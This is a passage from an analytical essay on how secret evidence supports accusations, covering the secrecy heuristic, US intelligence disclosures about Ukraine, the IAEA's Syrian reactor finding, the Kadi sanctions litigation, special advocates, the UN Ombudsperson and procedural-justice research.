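The MPs were suspicious of secret evidence, but people do not always respond that way. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on whether people take secrecy as a sign of quality. In the first, participants made recommendations about foreign political candidates and gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In the second, they rated documents from the State Department and the National Security Council more highly when the documents were secret than when they were public.

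In The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers described an experiment in which participants read two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. People rated the same information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret, and they thought decisions based on it were wiser.

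This may be partly reasonable. An official who writes a secret memo has less need to please the public, and agencies tend to protect what they value. But a secret label adds nothing to the reasoning in a paper the reader can already see. If people give a breach finding extra credit because its evidence is secret, the finding gains accepted legitimacy it doesn't deserve.

Differences between the experiments and the Commons debate could explain the opposite reactions. The participants could read the information, whereas MPs had to take the most sensitive intelligence on trust. The participants were also not asked to approve a military attack, and an old sale of jets does not remind people of a famous intelligence failure. People may well be impressed by secrecy until they remember a case in which it hid a mistake.

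*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) found, in two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, that disclosures by unnamed officials can increase support for using force because people infer that the policy will succeed. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* randomly varied the reason a government gave for negotiating in secret. Respondents generally disliked the secrecy, but they accepted it more readily if it protected sensitive information than if it spared the government criticism at home. Both studies measured approval of policies or methods, so they bear only indirectly on whether people would believe an accusation. They suggest, though, that a body withholding evidence should give its reason.

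### Warnings about Ukraine

In mid-October 2021, American intelligence chiefs told President Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Calabresi (2024), in *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets*, reports that Biden sent William Burns, the CIA's director, to Moscow to tell Vladimir Putin that the Americans knew of his plans. Burns and his colleagues then briefed their European allies, who were sceptical. A senior American intelligence official recalled the French, the Germans and others replying that the Americans always overreacted and that Russia had too much to lose.

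The White House decided to publish some of what it knew. As the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain in Good Authority, every government that uses intelligence in public faces a problem because the details that would persuade sceptics also show the target how it was watched. In June 2019 the United States accused Iran of attacking oil tankers and released a surveillance video of an Iranian vessel apparently removing an unexploded mine from one of them, but even allies questioned what the video showed. In 1962 Kennedy proved that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba by releasing detailed spy-plane photographs, but this did considerable harm to later intelligence gathering.

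In 2021, US officials partly got around the secrecy of their evidence by finding commercial satellite photographs that showed the same Russian troops as their spy satellites. They combined these with news reports and a few declassified details, and The Washington Post published the resulting story on 3 December. Readers did not have to take the US government's word that the troops were there, though they still had to trust it about Putin's intentions.

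The next disclosure had no such support. On 3 February 2022, US officials said Russia was planning to stage an attack in eastern Ukraine, and to film fake victims, as a pretext for war. Matt Lee, an Associated Press reporter, asked State Department spokesman Ned Price what evidence he had. Price repeated the allegation. Lee brought up the weapons never found in Iraq, and the exchange spread widely online. According to Calabresi, White House staff concluded that declassification would work only if it was credible enough to overcome the US record of bad intelligence and propaganda.

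Russia invaded on 24 February. Within two weeks General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, publicly acknowledged that the Americans had been right. French analysts had expected the toll of conquering Ukraine to deter Putin. The allies had mostly agreed about the troops, and the invasion settled their disagreement about what Putin would do with them.

The invasion did not confirm every American claim. On 18 February an explosion hit the separatist region of Donetsk, and local leaders asked Moscow to intervene. Calabresi treats these events as the staged pretext, but they amount to much less than the film that officials had described. American agencies had also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, but it held.

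### What being right could repair

Anyone who doubted the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine could check it by waiting a few months. Waiting would not have settled who fired the rockets at Ghouta, because the attack was already over and the suspect held the best evidence. Defectors, captured archives or inspectors might have brought that evidence out later, but nothing guaranteed that they would.

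A correct prediction is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. How far to believe a warning depends most on the agency's false-alarm rate, which a single correct warning does not measure. Suppose that two agencies each detect 90% of planned invasions, but one raises a false alarm 5% of the time and the other 30%. Both would have had a 90% chance of warning about the invasion of Ukraine, so a correct warning would not help an outsider tell which agency he was dealing with. He would have to examine military build-ups that did not end in war, such as Russia's in the spring of 2021, and see how often the agency had warned of an invasion. The correct warning about Ukraine still justifies some extra trust, because good sources inside a government probably reduce both missed invasions and false alarms.

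Some predictions cannot be checked even by waiting. In September 2023 the White House disclosed that Serbia was massing troops and heavy weapons near Kosovo. European governments put pressure on Serbia, and within days its troops were pulling back. The disclosure may have prevented an invasion, or Serbia may never have planned one. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, told Calabresi that the disclosures about Ukraine had delayed Russia by at least a week, but nobody outside the Kremlin can check that claim either.

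The White House made its improvised disclosures routine. Officials found material to publish about once a week, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, approved about two-thirds of the requests before intelligence officials decided what to clear. They released single facts or maps instead of whole reports, and only from assessments made with high confidence. Requiring high confidence offers less protection than it appears to, because the October 2002 estimate had wrongly expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons.

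Later disclosures were more often about secret facts than future events. During the war between Israel and Hamas that began in October 2023, the White House twice released intelligence that Hamas was using al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza as a command centre. After Israeli troops took the hospital, people still disagreed about whether what the troops found there proved the claim. The success in Ukraine also did not obviously improve the agencies' general reputation at home. In a University of Texas survey cited by Calabresi, the share of Americans who thought the agencies respected their privacy and civil liberties fell from 52% in 2020 to 44% in 2022. But people who think the agencies are intrusive could still think they are accurate.

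By 2025 the American government was contradicting itself over Iran. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. In June, Israel attacked Iran and said it was close to having one. President Trump said Gabbard was wrong, and American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites soon afterwards. Before the bombing, Gabbard said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to. This was consistent with her testimony, because being able to build a weapon is different from building one. Rafael Grossi, the director of the IAEA, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon. People now had a reason to doubt the president, even if they had come to trust the American agencies because of Ukraine.

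Allied intelligence services worried instead about whether Washington could keep a secret. Gioe, a former CIA analyst, wrote *The Shallow State* after senior officials accidentally included a journalist in a group chat about air strikes in Yemen. He warned that allies might respond by removing more of the detail that could reveal their sources before sharing intelligence. The recipients would then find the intelligence harder to vet, as the Americans had with Curveball's. The professionals he spoke to still expected cooperation against the spread of nuclear and other such weapons to "muddle along".

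## Syria's destroyed reactor: an inspectorate that used secret intelligence

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following April, American officials announced that it had been a secret nuclear reactor and published photographs of what they said was the reactor vessel. Other governments had good reason to be wary, only five years after Powell's speech. This time the accusation went to the IAEA, which had exposed the Niger documents as forgeries.

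In 2011, the IAEA judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its Board of Governors declared Syria in breach. The agency had relied partly on images from unnamed governments. In 2026, after the Assad government fell, inspectors found fuel for the reactor. Outsiders rarely get such a good chance to check a finding that rested on undisclosed evidence.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010) records that the agency received the allegation only in April 2008. Syria had already cleared and levelled the site by the end of October 2007. The agency later said it regretted that nobody had told it in time and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

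### What the agency found and what states gave it

Syria had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which obliged it to declare its nuclear material and facilities and let inspectors check them. Syria let inspectors visit Dair Alzour once, in June 2008, and said the building had been a military installation connected with missiles. The agency set out its evidence in a May 2011 report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*. The report usually identifies which evidence the agency gathered itself and which came from member states, so a reader who distrusts those states can set their evidence aside.

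During the visit, inspectors took samples that contained graphite, stainless steel and chemically processed particles of natural (unenriched) uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israel's missiles. The agency thought this unlikely because of the particles' form and distribution, but it could not determine where they came from. The graphite particles were too small for the agency to tell whether they were pure enough for a reactor, and the steel was suitable for a reactor but also had other uses.

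The water pipes were better evidence. Syria said that the pumps at the site supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away. The inspectors concluded from satellite images and their own visit that, before the bombing, the pumps were not connected to the plant. They supplied the destroyed building, and a return pipe led from there to the river. After the bombing, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and connected the pumps to the plant. The pumps could have cooled a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat, about as much as North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. A building for missiles would not have needed so much water. Commercial satellite images also showed that the destroyed building had similar dimensions to the Yongbyon reactor.

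The agency depended mostly on other governments for information about the inside of the building. Two member states supplied images taken shortly after the bombing, in which the agency identified a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pool for spent fuel. A photograph from a member state suggested that Syria had added walls and roof sections to disguise the building's shape. The agency used all its information, including the published photographs of the vessel, to estimate that the reactor core had 843 fuel channels.

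The agency's only independent check on the images of the ruins was to compare them with a radar image it had bought, taken soon after the strike. They matched as far as the radar image's resolution allowed. The match made a crude forgery unlikely, but the comparison probably could not have revealed careful changes to small details.

The agency also left some accusations unresolved. Its informants had named three other sites that they said were connected to the reactor, but the agency said it knew too little to assess them. It had learned that Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. The commission stopped the deliveries after the bombing. The agency concluded only that it could not rule out a nuclear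 use.

Syria knew the main accusation in detail and had three years to answer it. The agency repeatedly asked for building records, access to the debris and visits to the three other sites. Syria replied that it had no obligation to provide more, because all the sites were military and non-nuclear. The agency said the safeguards agreement had no military exception, and offered to arrange access that would protect Syria's secrets. Nothing in the report indicates that Syria saw the images other governments had supplied, which is a weakness by the standard of equality of arms. But Syria could have answered much of the case without them, for example by producing the plans of a missile building.

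### From "very likely" to a breach

In a footnote, the agency defended its use of "very likely". It said it had recognised since the early years of such agreements that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance was impossible, so it had to draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. Its director, Yukiya Amano, called the judgement the agency's "best assessment", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

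The Board's resolution of 9 June 2011, also titled *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), quotes the agency's words "very likely" in its preamble. Its first operative paragraph drops them and finds that Syria's "undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor" was a breach. The Board had no evidence beyond the agency's to justify the extra certainty. It probably dropped the qualification because a state is either in breach of an agreement or not, but anyone judging how likely it was that Syria had built a reactor should have kept to the agency's wording.

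Seventeen states voted for the resolution, six voted against, including Russia and China, and eleven abstained. Fewer than half of the Board's 35 members therefore supported it. The resolution reported Syria to the UN Security Council, which took no action. It also made the agency's restricted reports on Syria public, which let outsiders follow the reasoning even though they could not see all the images.

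### What inspectors found after Assad fell

In 2024, the agency took samples at the three other sites. Rafael Grossi, who by then led the agency, told the Board that it had found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, some consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2025). Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government gave the agency unrestricted access in June 2025.

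The decisive discovery came from the Syrians, who told the agency in a letter of 17 July 2026 about a site it had not known of. Inspectors visited in August and had to tear down walls and go through narrow passages to reach the hidden material, according to Grossi's account in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes of it was in 8,808 fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı* in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. The agency concluded that Syria had made the fuel itself.

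Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling equipment that the agency called consistent with a reactor. Hindustan Times' *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* reports that the agency confirmed its earlier assessment that the reactor was cooled by gas and used graphite to slow the neutrons.

The 8,808 fuel rods also roughly fit the agency's 2011 estimate of 843 channels, if the reactor was like Yongbyon's. They come to a little over ten rods per channel, and each channel in a reactor of that kind holds a stack of about ten.

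Syria's new rulers had reasons to blame Assad and please Western governments, so their word alone would not have been enough to confirm the 2011 finding. But inspectors examined the uranium themselves, and it is hard to see how a poor country recovering from civil war could have faked thousands of fuel rods. The finding was almost certainly right.

The agency's new report was confidential, so the public still learned most of this from news agencies, which described what they had seen of it. Their accounts are not quite consistent. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, wrote that the agency had confirmed the building was a reactor under construction. Eight days later, Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, wrote that it had confirmed this was "very likely". Both versions support the 2011 judgement.

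It is still unclear what the reactor was for and who helped to build it. Grossi said that this type of reactor was very efficient at making material for nuclear weapons, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". According to Arab News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*, Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, saw no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and suggested that the plutonium might have been meant for North Korea. American intelligence had said that North Korea helped to build the reactor, but Zappei and Colborne (2026) report in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* that nobody had asked Grossi to investigate this further. The Board's finding did not depend on either question, because Syria had to declare the reactor whatever it was for and whoever had helped.

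The case improves the IAEA's track record in a way that another correct accusation by an intelligence agency would not. Later evidence has now supported the inspectors both when they doubted an American accusation, over Iraq, and when they endorsed one, over Syria. But Iraq is only one case of an innocent state, and one case is far too few to measure the IAEA's false-alarm rate.

### The case for keeping informants' secrets

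The agency's case would have been weaker if it had refused all evidence it couldn't publish. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to report other states' violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. An international organisation can solve this problem if it can analyse and act on intelligence without sharing it widely. On this view, inspectors who had to publish all their evidence would have less of it and catch fewer violators.

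They tested the argument with new data on intelligence that states disclosed to the IAEA, and with an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing directly supports their argument. The drop in suspected facilities is harder to interpret, because the count depends on what others notice as well as on what states build. In the abstract of their 2017 working paper, they claimed "fewer nuclear-related transgressions", but the published wording is more cautious. Reforms like these also tend to come with other changes, such as wider inspection powers, which could themselves discourage cheating.

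Dair Alzour shows that a government planning to bomb a site has a reason to withhold intelligence from inspectors, however well they protect it. Israel and the United States had intelligence about the building before the raid but did not give it to the IAEA. They may have worried about leaks. But even if the agency had leaked nothing, it would have had to ask Syria for access, and the request would have warned Syria that someone knew about the building.

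Carnegie and Carson also warn that secrecy gives well-informed states a subtle influence over the organisation. Without forging anything, these states can choose which violations to report. Suppose ten states are cheating and five of them are friends of the only government with good intelligence. If that government reports only the other five, the inspectorate could be right in every finding it makes and still never accuse one of the friends. The five accused states could fairly complain that it enforced the rules only against them.

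There is evidence that the United States has made such choices, although friendship was not the only motive. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) models a game between a state that may cheat, an enforcer that can see whether it does, and a third state that learns of the cheating only if the enforcer reveals it. If the enforcer can punish the cheat hard enough to make it stop, the enforcer gains by going public, which also reassures the third state. If it can't, it does better to keep quiet, because publicity may lead the third state to conclude that violations are common and carry little stigma, or to feel threatened by its neighbour's weapons and start its own programme.

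Declassified American documents fit this pattern. Carnegie and Carson found that US leaders obscured violations when they thought a country's nuclear progress was irreversible and would lead others to break the rules. Otherwise they shared what they knew, to reassure other states and organise punishment. The April 2008 announcement about Dair Alzour is consistent with this, since the reactor had already been destroyed and Syria's neighbours had less reason to respond with nuclear programmes of their own. When an inspectorate reports nothing about a country, the reason may therefore be only that the states with intelligence saw no advantage in sharing it.

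Despite these dangers, inspectorates probably have to use intelligence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence services and international inspectorates have complementary strengths. Intelligence services are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while inspectorates can visit sites to confirm or disprove an allegation because states regard them as legitimate. Arms control agreements generally permit intelligence sharing, which appears to have become more common, particularly during the IAEA's investigation of Iran, but remains controversial. Acton says that an intelligence service may lose a source by sharing, and that an inspectorate may come to look like a tool of whoever supplies the intelligence.

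In Syria, the IAEA and the governments that gave it intelligence each contributed something the other could not. The IAEA was already inspecting a small declared research reactor there, but it learned of Dair Alzour only when governments told it. Those governments could not take samples from the ground or question Syrian officials about the pumps, and many people would have distrusted their results if they had.

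### Could the agency's reputation replace disclosure?

The IAEA's experience in 2011 suggests that reputation cannot replace disclosure. Even after its success over Iraq, the agency won over only half of the 34 states that voted or abstained on Syria.

Every Board member received the same report from the agency, so the report cannot explain why those states voted differently. A few members had supplied intelligence and so knew more than the rest, but most had to rely on what the agency told them. Political alignment explains the best-known votes more easily. The United States, which had made the accusation, and its European allies voted in favour, while Russia, Syria's most powerful ally, voted against.

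But the vote probably understates how many governments believed the finding. Voting for the resolution meant both accepting that there had been a reactor and reporting Syria to the Security Council. Russia argued that a site that no longer existed could not threaten international peace, and a government could agree with this while privately believing the agency's whole report. Syria had also promised to cooperate two days after the report appeared, which gave cautious members a reason to wait.

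The finding also rested on more than the agency's reputation. A reader who distrusted every state that supplied images could set those images aside and would still have to explain the uranium particles, the cooling system and Syria's account of the pumps. This remaining evidence would not have shown what was inside the building, but it made the missile story hard to believe. The agency's reputation mattered most for claims about the interior, where readers had to trust that its analysts had interpreted the images correctly and would have noticed a fake.

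On 9 September 2026, the Board agreed by consensus to end its 2011 finding. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had proposed the resolution, which commended Syria for "resolving its non-compliance". No member objected to that wording, which presupposes a breach. Britain's delegate told the Board that "we now know" the Assad government had built an undeclared reactor. Syria's foreign ministry called the decision an "important diplomatic and legal achievement", according to Yeni Şafak's *Syria hails IAEA move to close nuclear file as 'historic'*.

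This agreement is poor evidence that facts eventually outweigh political alliances, because the politics had changed too. Assad was gone, so Russia no longer had an allied government in Damascus to defend, and the new government wanted the matter closed. Members were also voting to lift a finding, which is easier to support than imposing one. If inspectors had somehow found the same fuel rods while Assad was in power, the vote would have been a much better test of whether evidence could change the minds of states that had rejected the finding in 2011.

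## The Kadi case: sanctions on a man who could not see the evidence

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent seven years under international sanctions before the United Nations gave him its reasons, whereas Syria knew which building the IAEA suspected and had three years to explain it. On 17 October 2001, five weeks after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, a committee of the UN Security Council added Kadi to its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden, which required all UN members to freeze his assets. The European Union (EU) listed him two days later.

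Legally, such a listing is a precaution, not a punishment. But it publicly declares that someone has supported terrorists, so it works much like a breach finding. The United States had proposed Kadi's name, so the EU was in the position of a third state that had to act on another government's accusation without seeing the evidence.

### Twelve years in court

Kadi sued in December 2001. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in 2005 because it thought it had almost no power to review measures that the Security Council had required. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council* (2008). It held that every EU measure must respect fundamental rights, even one that carries out a UN decision. The EU had given Kadi no chance to answer the evidence against him, so the court annulled the freeze as it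 applied to him. It left the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

The UN committee then released a summary of its reasons, about a page long. The European Commission, the EU's executive, forwarded it to Kadi and gave him 19 days to respond. He sent documents showing that officials in Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had dropped criminal inquiries into him, and he asked to see the evidence. On 28 November 2008 the Commission decided to keep him on the list. It had no evidence to show him, because the UN had given it only the summary.

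Kadi sued again, and the General Court ruled for him in 2010. It found that the Commission had respected his rights only superficially, because the Commission considered itself bound by the UN committee's findings and made no real effort to answer his evidence. The Commission, the Council of the EU and Britain appealed, and thirteen other governments supported them. They argued that disclosure could help terrorists evade the sanctions. They also pointed out that the state proposing a listing supplied the evidence to the UN committee, usually in confidence.

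### What the judges required in 2013

The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeal on 18 July 2013. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) explains what an authority must do when it freezes someone's assets because the UN has listed him, and how judges should check the decision. The authority must give him at least the summary of reasons, let him answer, and consider his answer carefully and impartially. If the summary is not enough for that, it should ask the UN committee for more information. When it first lists someone, it may freeze his assets before giving him the reasons, since a warning would let him move the money, but it must then give them as soon as possible. It must hear him before deciding to keep him on the list.

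If the accused goes to court, the judges check whether the reasons are specific enough for him to answer. They then check whether evidence supports at least one reason that would justify the freeze by itself. The burden of proof is on the authority, but it only has to produce enough of the file to support the reasons it relies on.

The judges may ask for any relevant evidence, and secrecy is not a valid reason to withhold it from them. If the authority cannot or will not produce it, for instance because the file stays in Washington, the judges must decide on the material they have and disregard any reason that material does not establish.

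The court was more flexible about keeping evidence from the accused. If the authority shows the judges evidence but wants to withhold it from him, the judges decide whether its security reasons are good. If they reject those reasons, the authority must disclose the evidence or do without it. If they accept them, they may use the evidence, perhaps after giving the accused a summary, but they must consider whether his inability to answer it makes it weaker. This makes sense because an incriminating document may have an innocent explanation that only he knows.

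In 2013 the EU's courts had no procedure for receiving evidence that one side could not see. The General Court adopted one only in 2015, so the governments that complained about having to share secrets with judges had a valid concern.

The General Court had faulted the Commission for failing to disclose evidence, but the European Court of Justice (ECJ) held that the Commission could not disclose evidence it had never had. *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (European Sanctions, 2013) notes that the ECJ ruled against the listing because nobody had substantiated the reasons for it. By examining those reasons one by one, the ECJ may have come closer than the General Court did to reviewing the UN's own decision.

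### The five allegations

The court rejected the vaguest allegation without needing to look at any evidence. The UN's summary said that Kadi had owned several firms in Albania that funnelled money to extremists or employed them, and that bin Laden had provided working capital for up to five of them. It did not name the firms or the extremists, or say when any of this happened, so even an innocent man with complete records would not have known which ones to produce.

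The Court of Justice of the European Union found the other four allegations specific enough. One concerned the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity that Kadi admitted he had helped to found and direct. According to the summary, it had operated under an organisation co-founded by bin Laden and had joined al-Qaeda after June 2001. Kadi submitted the charity's constitution and documents to support his claim that it had stopped operating by 1998 at the latest. The Commission replied that the charity could still have joined al-Qaeda, because it might have continued to exist as a legal entity. That was possible, but nobody produced evidence of it.

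In 1992 Kadi hired Al-Ayadi to run the charity's European offices. According to the summary, Al-Ayadi was working under agreements with bin Laden at the time, and Julaidan, who had recommended him, was an al-Qaeda financier. Kadi said he had wanted someone with humanitarian experience to help refugees from the Balkan wars, and had no reason then to suspect either man. The UN did not list them until 2001 and 2002. This allegation was probably the strongest, since Kadi admitted the hiring. The court said it might have justified the EU's original listing, but that a 1992 appointment could not justify keeping Kadi on the list in 2008 without further evidence.

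The summary also relied on a statement attributed to Talad Fuad Kassem, the leader of a militant group. In 1995 he had allegedly said that the charity supported a battalion of Islamist fighters in Bosnia. Kadi said he knew nothing of Kassem. The court had no evidence to judge whether Kassem had said this or how reliable he was.

The last allegation was that planning sessions for an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia "may have" taken place at a Sarajevo bank in which Kadi was a major shareholder. The General Court had thought this too vague. The higher court disagreed, because a listing may rest on suspicion if the suspicion is justified. Kadi cited auditors' reports for 1999 to 2002 and an analyst's report for a Swiss magistrate, and said they contained no indication that the bank had funded terrorism. He added that the Saudi authorities had never questioned him about the alleged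 plot. The court did not require him to prove that the meetings had not taken place, and he had not done so. The allegation failed too, because the Commission had no evidence that the meetings had happened.

### Was Kadi innocent?

The court did not decide whether Kadi had supported terrorism, and it had too little evidence to do so. In March 2012 a federal judge in Washington had upheld the separate American sanctions against him. American law allowed the government to show the judge classified evidence in private but required him to defer heavily to the government's assessment, so his ruling is weak evidence of guilt. The UN committee removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, and the EU followed. He had therefore regained access to his assets in Europe before the court in Luxembourg ruled, and its ruling mainly restored his reputation. The US Treasury removed him from its own list in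 2014.

A court has a good reason to give no weight to evidence it has not seen. If judges gave weight to unseen evidence, a government with a weak file would do best to withhold it. But under this rule, courts will annul some sanctions on real terrorists because the accuser would not risk exposing a source. Someone estimating whether Kadi was guilty, however, should give the American accusation some weight, depending on how reliable the Americans are, because they may have had good evidence that they would not share with Brussels.

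### Special advocates and the gist

Britain had long let judges rely on evidence that the accused could not see, in some deportation and detention cases and later for control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. To make these hearings fairer, it appointed special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who contest secret evidence on behalf of the accused. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009), the Court of Appeal said these advocates can ask for further documents, argue for more disclosure and test the government's evidence.

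Special advocates' main handicap is that they cannot freely discuss the secret evidence with the person they represent. Under the rules described in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), an advocate who has received the secret material needs the court's permission to communicate with the accused. Suppose an informant says that a suspect met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 4 May, but the suspect was in hospital that day. The advocate can attack the informant's reliability but cannot ask the suspect where he was, and the suspect does not know that the date matters. In 2011, most of Britain's special advocates signed a statement calling these procedures inherently unfair.

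The leading ruling on this problem is *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), from the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's court. Eleven men whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists brought the case. The judges agreed that a special advocate could partly make up for the secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. He therefore needs a gist, a summary of the secret evidence full enough for him to answer the core allegation. For example, a man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates can offer an alibi. The hearing is unfair if the detainee receives only general assertions and the case against him depends decisively on secret evidence.

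Four of the men won on this point. Two knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists. One had seen evidence of large sums moving through a bank account, and the other had seen evidence of money raised by fraud. But the evidence that supposedly connected the money to terrorism was secret, so they had little to respond to.

In June 2009 nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the same requirement applied to control orders, according to Law Gazette's *Closed material*. Lord Hoffmann, one of the nine, thought the European ruling was wrong and might destroy the control order system, but he considered himself bound by it. The government now had to choose between protecting a secret and keeping its restrictions on a suspect. In some later cases ministers revoked the orders because they did not want to disclose more.

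The right to a gist has limits. Employment Cases Update's *Home Office v Tariq* (2011) reports that the Supreme Court, by eight votes to one, refused to require one for an employee who had lost his security clearance, but not his liberty, and was suing the Home Office.

Even a good gist does not let the accused question a witness or check a document for forgery. It helps most when he has his own evidence to rebut it. Powell in effect gave Iraq a gist of the evidence on both the aluminium tubes and the mobile factories. Iraq could answer the claim about the tubes with designs and purchase records, but it had no comparable evidence about factories that had never existed, so it needed someone to question the informant, Curveball, to clear itself.

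### The UN Ombudsperson

In December 2009, after the first Kadi judgment and similar criticism elsewhere, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests to be removed from the al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, talks to the applicant and sends the committee a report. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee rejects it or a member refers it to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. According to the United Nations, the committee had never overturned a recommendation as of May 2024.

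The United Nations' *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur soumis en application de la résolution 2734* (2025) counts 105 requests decided through this process by March 2025. The committee granted 72, or 69%, and removed 67 people and 28 organisations. The rate has fallen since December 2021, when the committee had granted 65 requests and refused 23 (United Nations, 2021). It granted only 7 of the next 17. People with the weakest cases against them may have applied early, though 17 requests are too few to be sure of a trend.

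The 69% figure does not measure how many listings were mistakes, because people with good cases are more likely to apply and the Ombudsperson asks whether a listing is justified now. Someone who has left al-Qaeda can therefore succeed even if the original accusation was true. But many of the people removed would probably have stayed on the list without an independent review of their files.

Kadi told the Court of Justice of the European Union that the process was inadequate. An applicant does not see the evidence or a detailed statement of reasons, and has no right to be heard by the committee that makes the decision. The Ombudsperson cannot force governments to hand anything over. The court agreed that the UN's procedures still did not guarantee effective judicial protection. Kadi had, however, left the UN list through the Ombudsperson nine months before the ruling.

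By March 2025 the Ombudsperson had 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified information. The reports on individual cases remained confidential, so outsiders could not check the reasoning. The office was also short of money and had to postpone one applicant's interview because it could not pay for the trip. Richard Malanjum, the Ombudsperson, had been pressing to make his office more independent. In March he announced that he would resign from 1 October.

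### Do people accept a decision more readily after a hearing?

Besides exposing mistakes, a hearing may make the loser more willing to accept the result. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments that put students in mock disputes. In some, each side presented its own case, and in others the decision-maker controlled the inquiry. Participants were generally more satisfied when they could present their own case, whether they won or lost. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), Thibaut and Walker concluded that people in a serious dispute will let an outsider decide it if they keep control over what the outsider hears. Someone facing secret evidence loses much of that control.

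Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted this control because it helped them get a fair result. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether that was the only reason. They gave 179 students a task with a performance target. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and others not at all. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest. But those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did, so people seem to value being heard even when it cannot help them.

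The psychologist Tom Tyler looked for similar effects outside the laboratory. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to regard these authorities as legitimate, and those who did were more likely to say they obeyed the law. In a 1996 review covering 45 samples, Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld found that a fair procedure matters most when the outcome is bad, which is encouraging for a body that has to announce unwelcome findings.

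Surveys such as Tyler's cannot rule out the opposite explanation, that people who already respect the authorities judge their behaviour more kindly. Field experiments have given mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, researchers randomly chose half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations and had police follow a script designed to show respect and explain their actions. Drivers who heard the script thought the police were fairer. In a similar experiment in Scotland, drivers who met the new approach were less satisfied than those who met the usual procedure.

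The result about students who spoke too late should also worry anyone who cares about deserved legitimacy, because a panel could make its findings more acceptable by holding hearings it intended to ignore. The Commission's request for Kadi's comments in 2008 came close to such a hearing, and it did not placate him. Sham hearings can also backfire. In an experiment published in 1979, Robert Folger and colleagues found that having a say could make people angrier about an unfair outcome if they learned that others thought it unfair too.

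### Does a state need the same protection?

These findings may not carry over to states, because a government does not have feelings that a judge can soothe by treating it with respect. The closest research is by the political scientists Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman, who study fairness in international negotiations. In a 2011 analysis of 16 peace agreements from the early 1990s, they found that difficult conflicts did less damage to an agreement's survival when principles of justice, especially equality, were central to its terms. *Equality Matters* (2012), their study of civil wars, found that fair negotiating procedures tended to go with agreements based on equality, and that these agreements lasted longer. In *Procedures Matter* (2014), they found that fair procedures also went with more effective agreements in trade talks between states.

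This evidence is only weakly relevant to breach findings. Parties that already trust each other may both negotiate fairly and keep their promises, so the fairness may not have caused the success. An accused state also cannot refuse a finding the way a negotiator can refuse to sign an agreement. Albin and Druckman's work gives some reason to expect that governments care about fair treatment, but it does not show that a hearing would lead them to accept an accusation.

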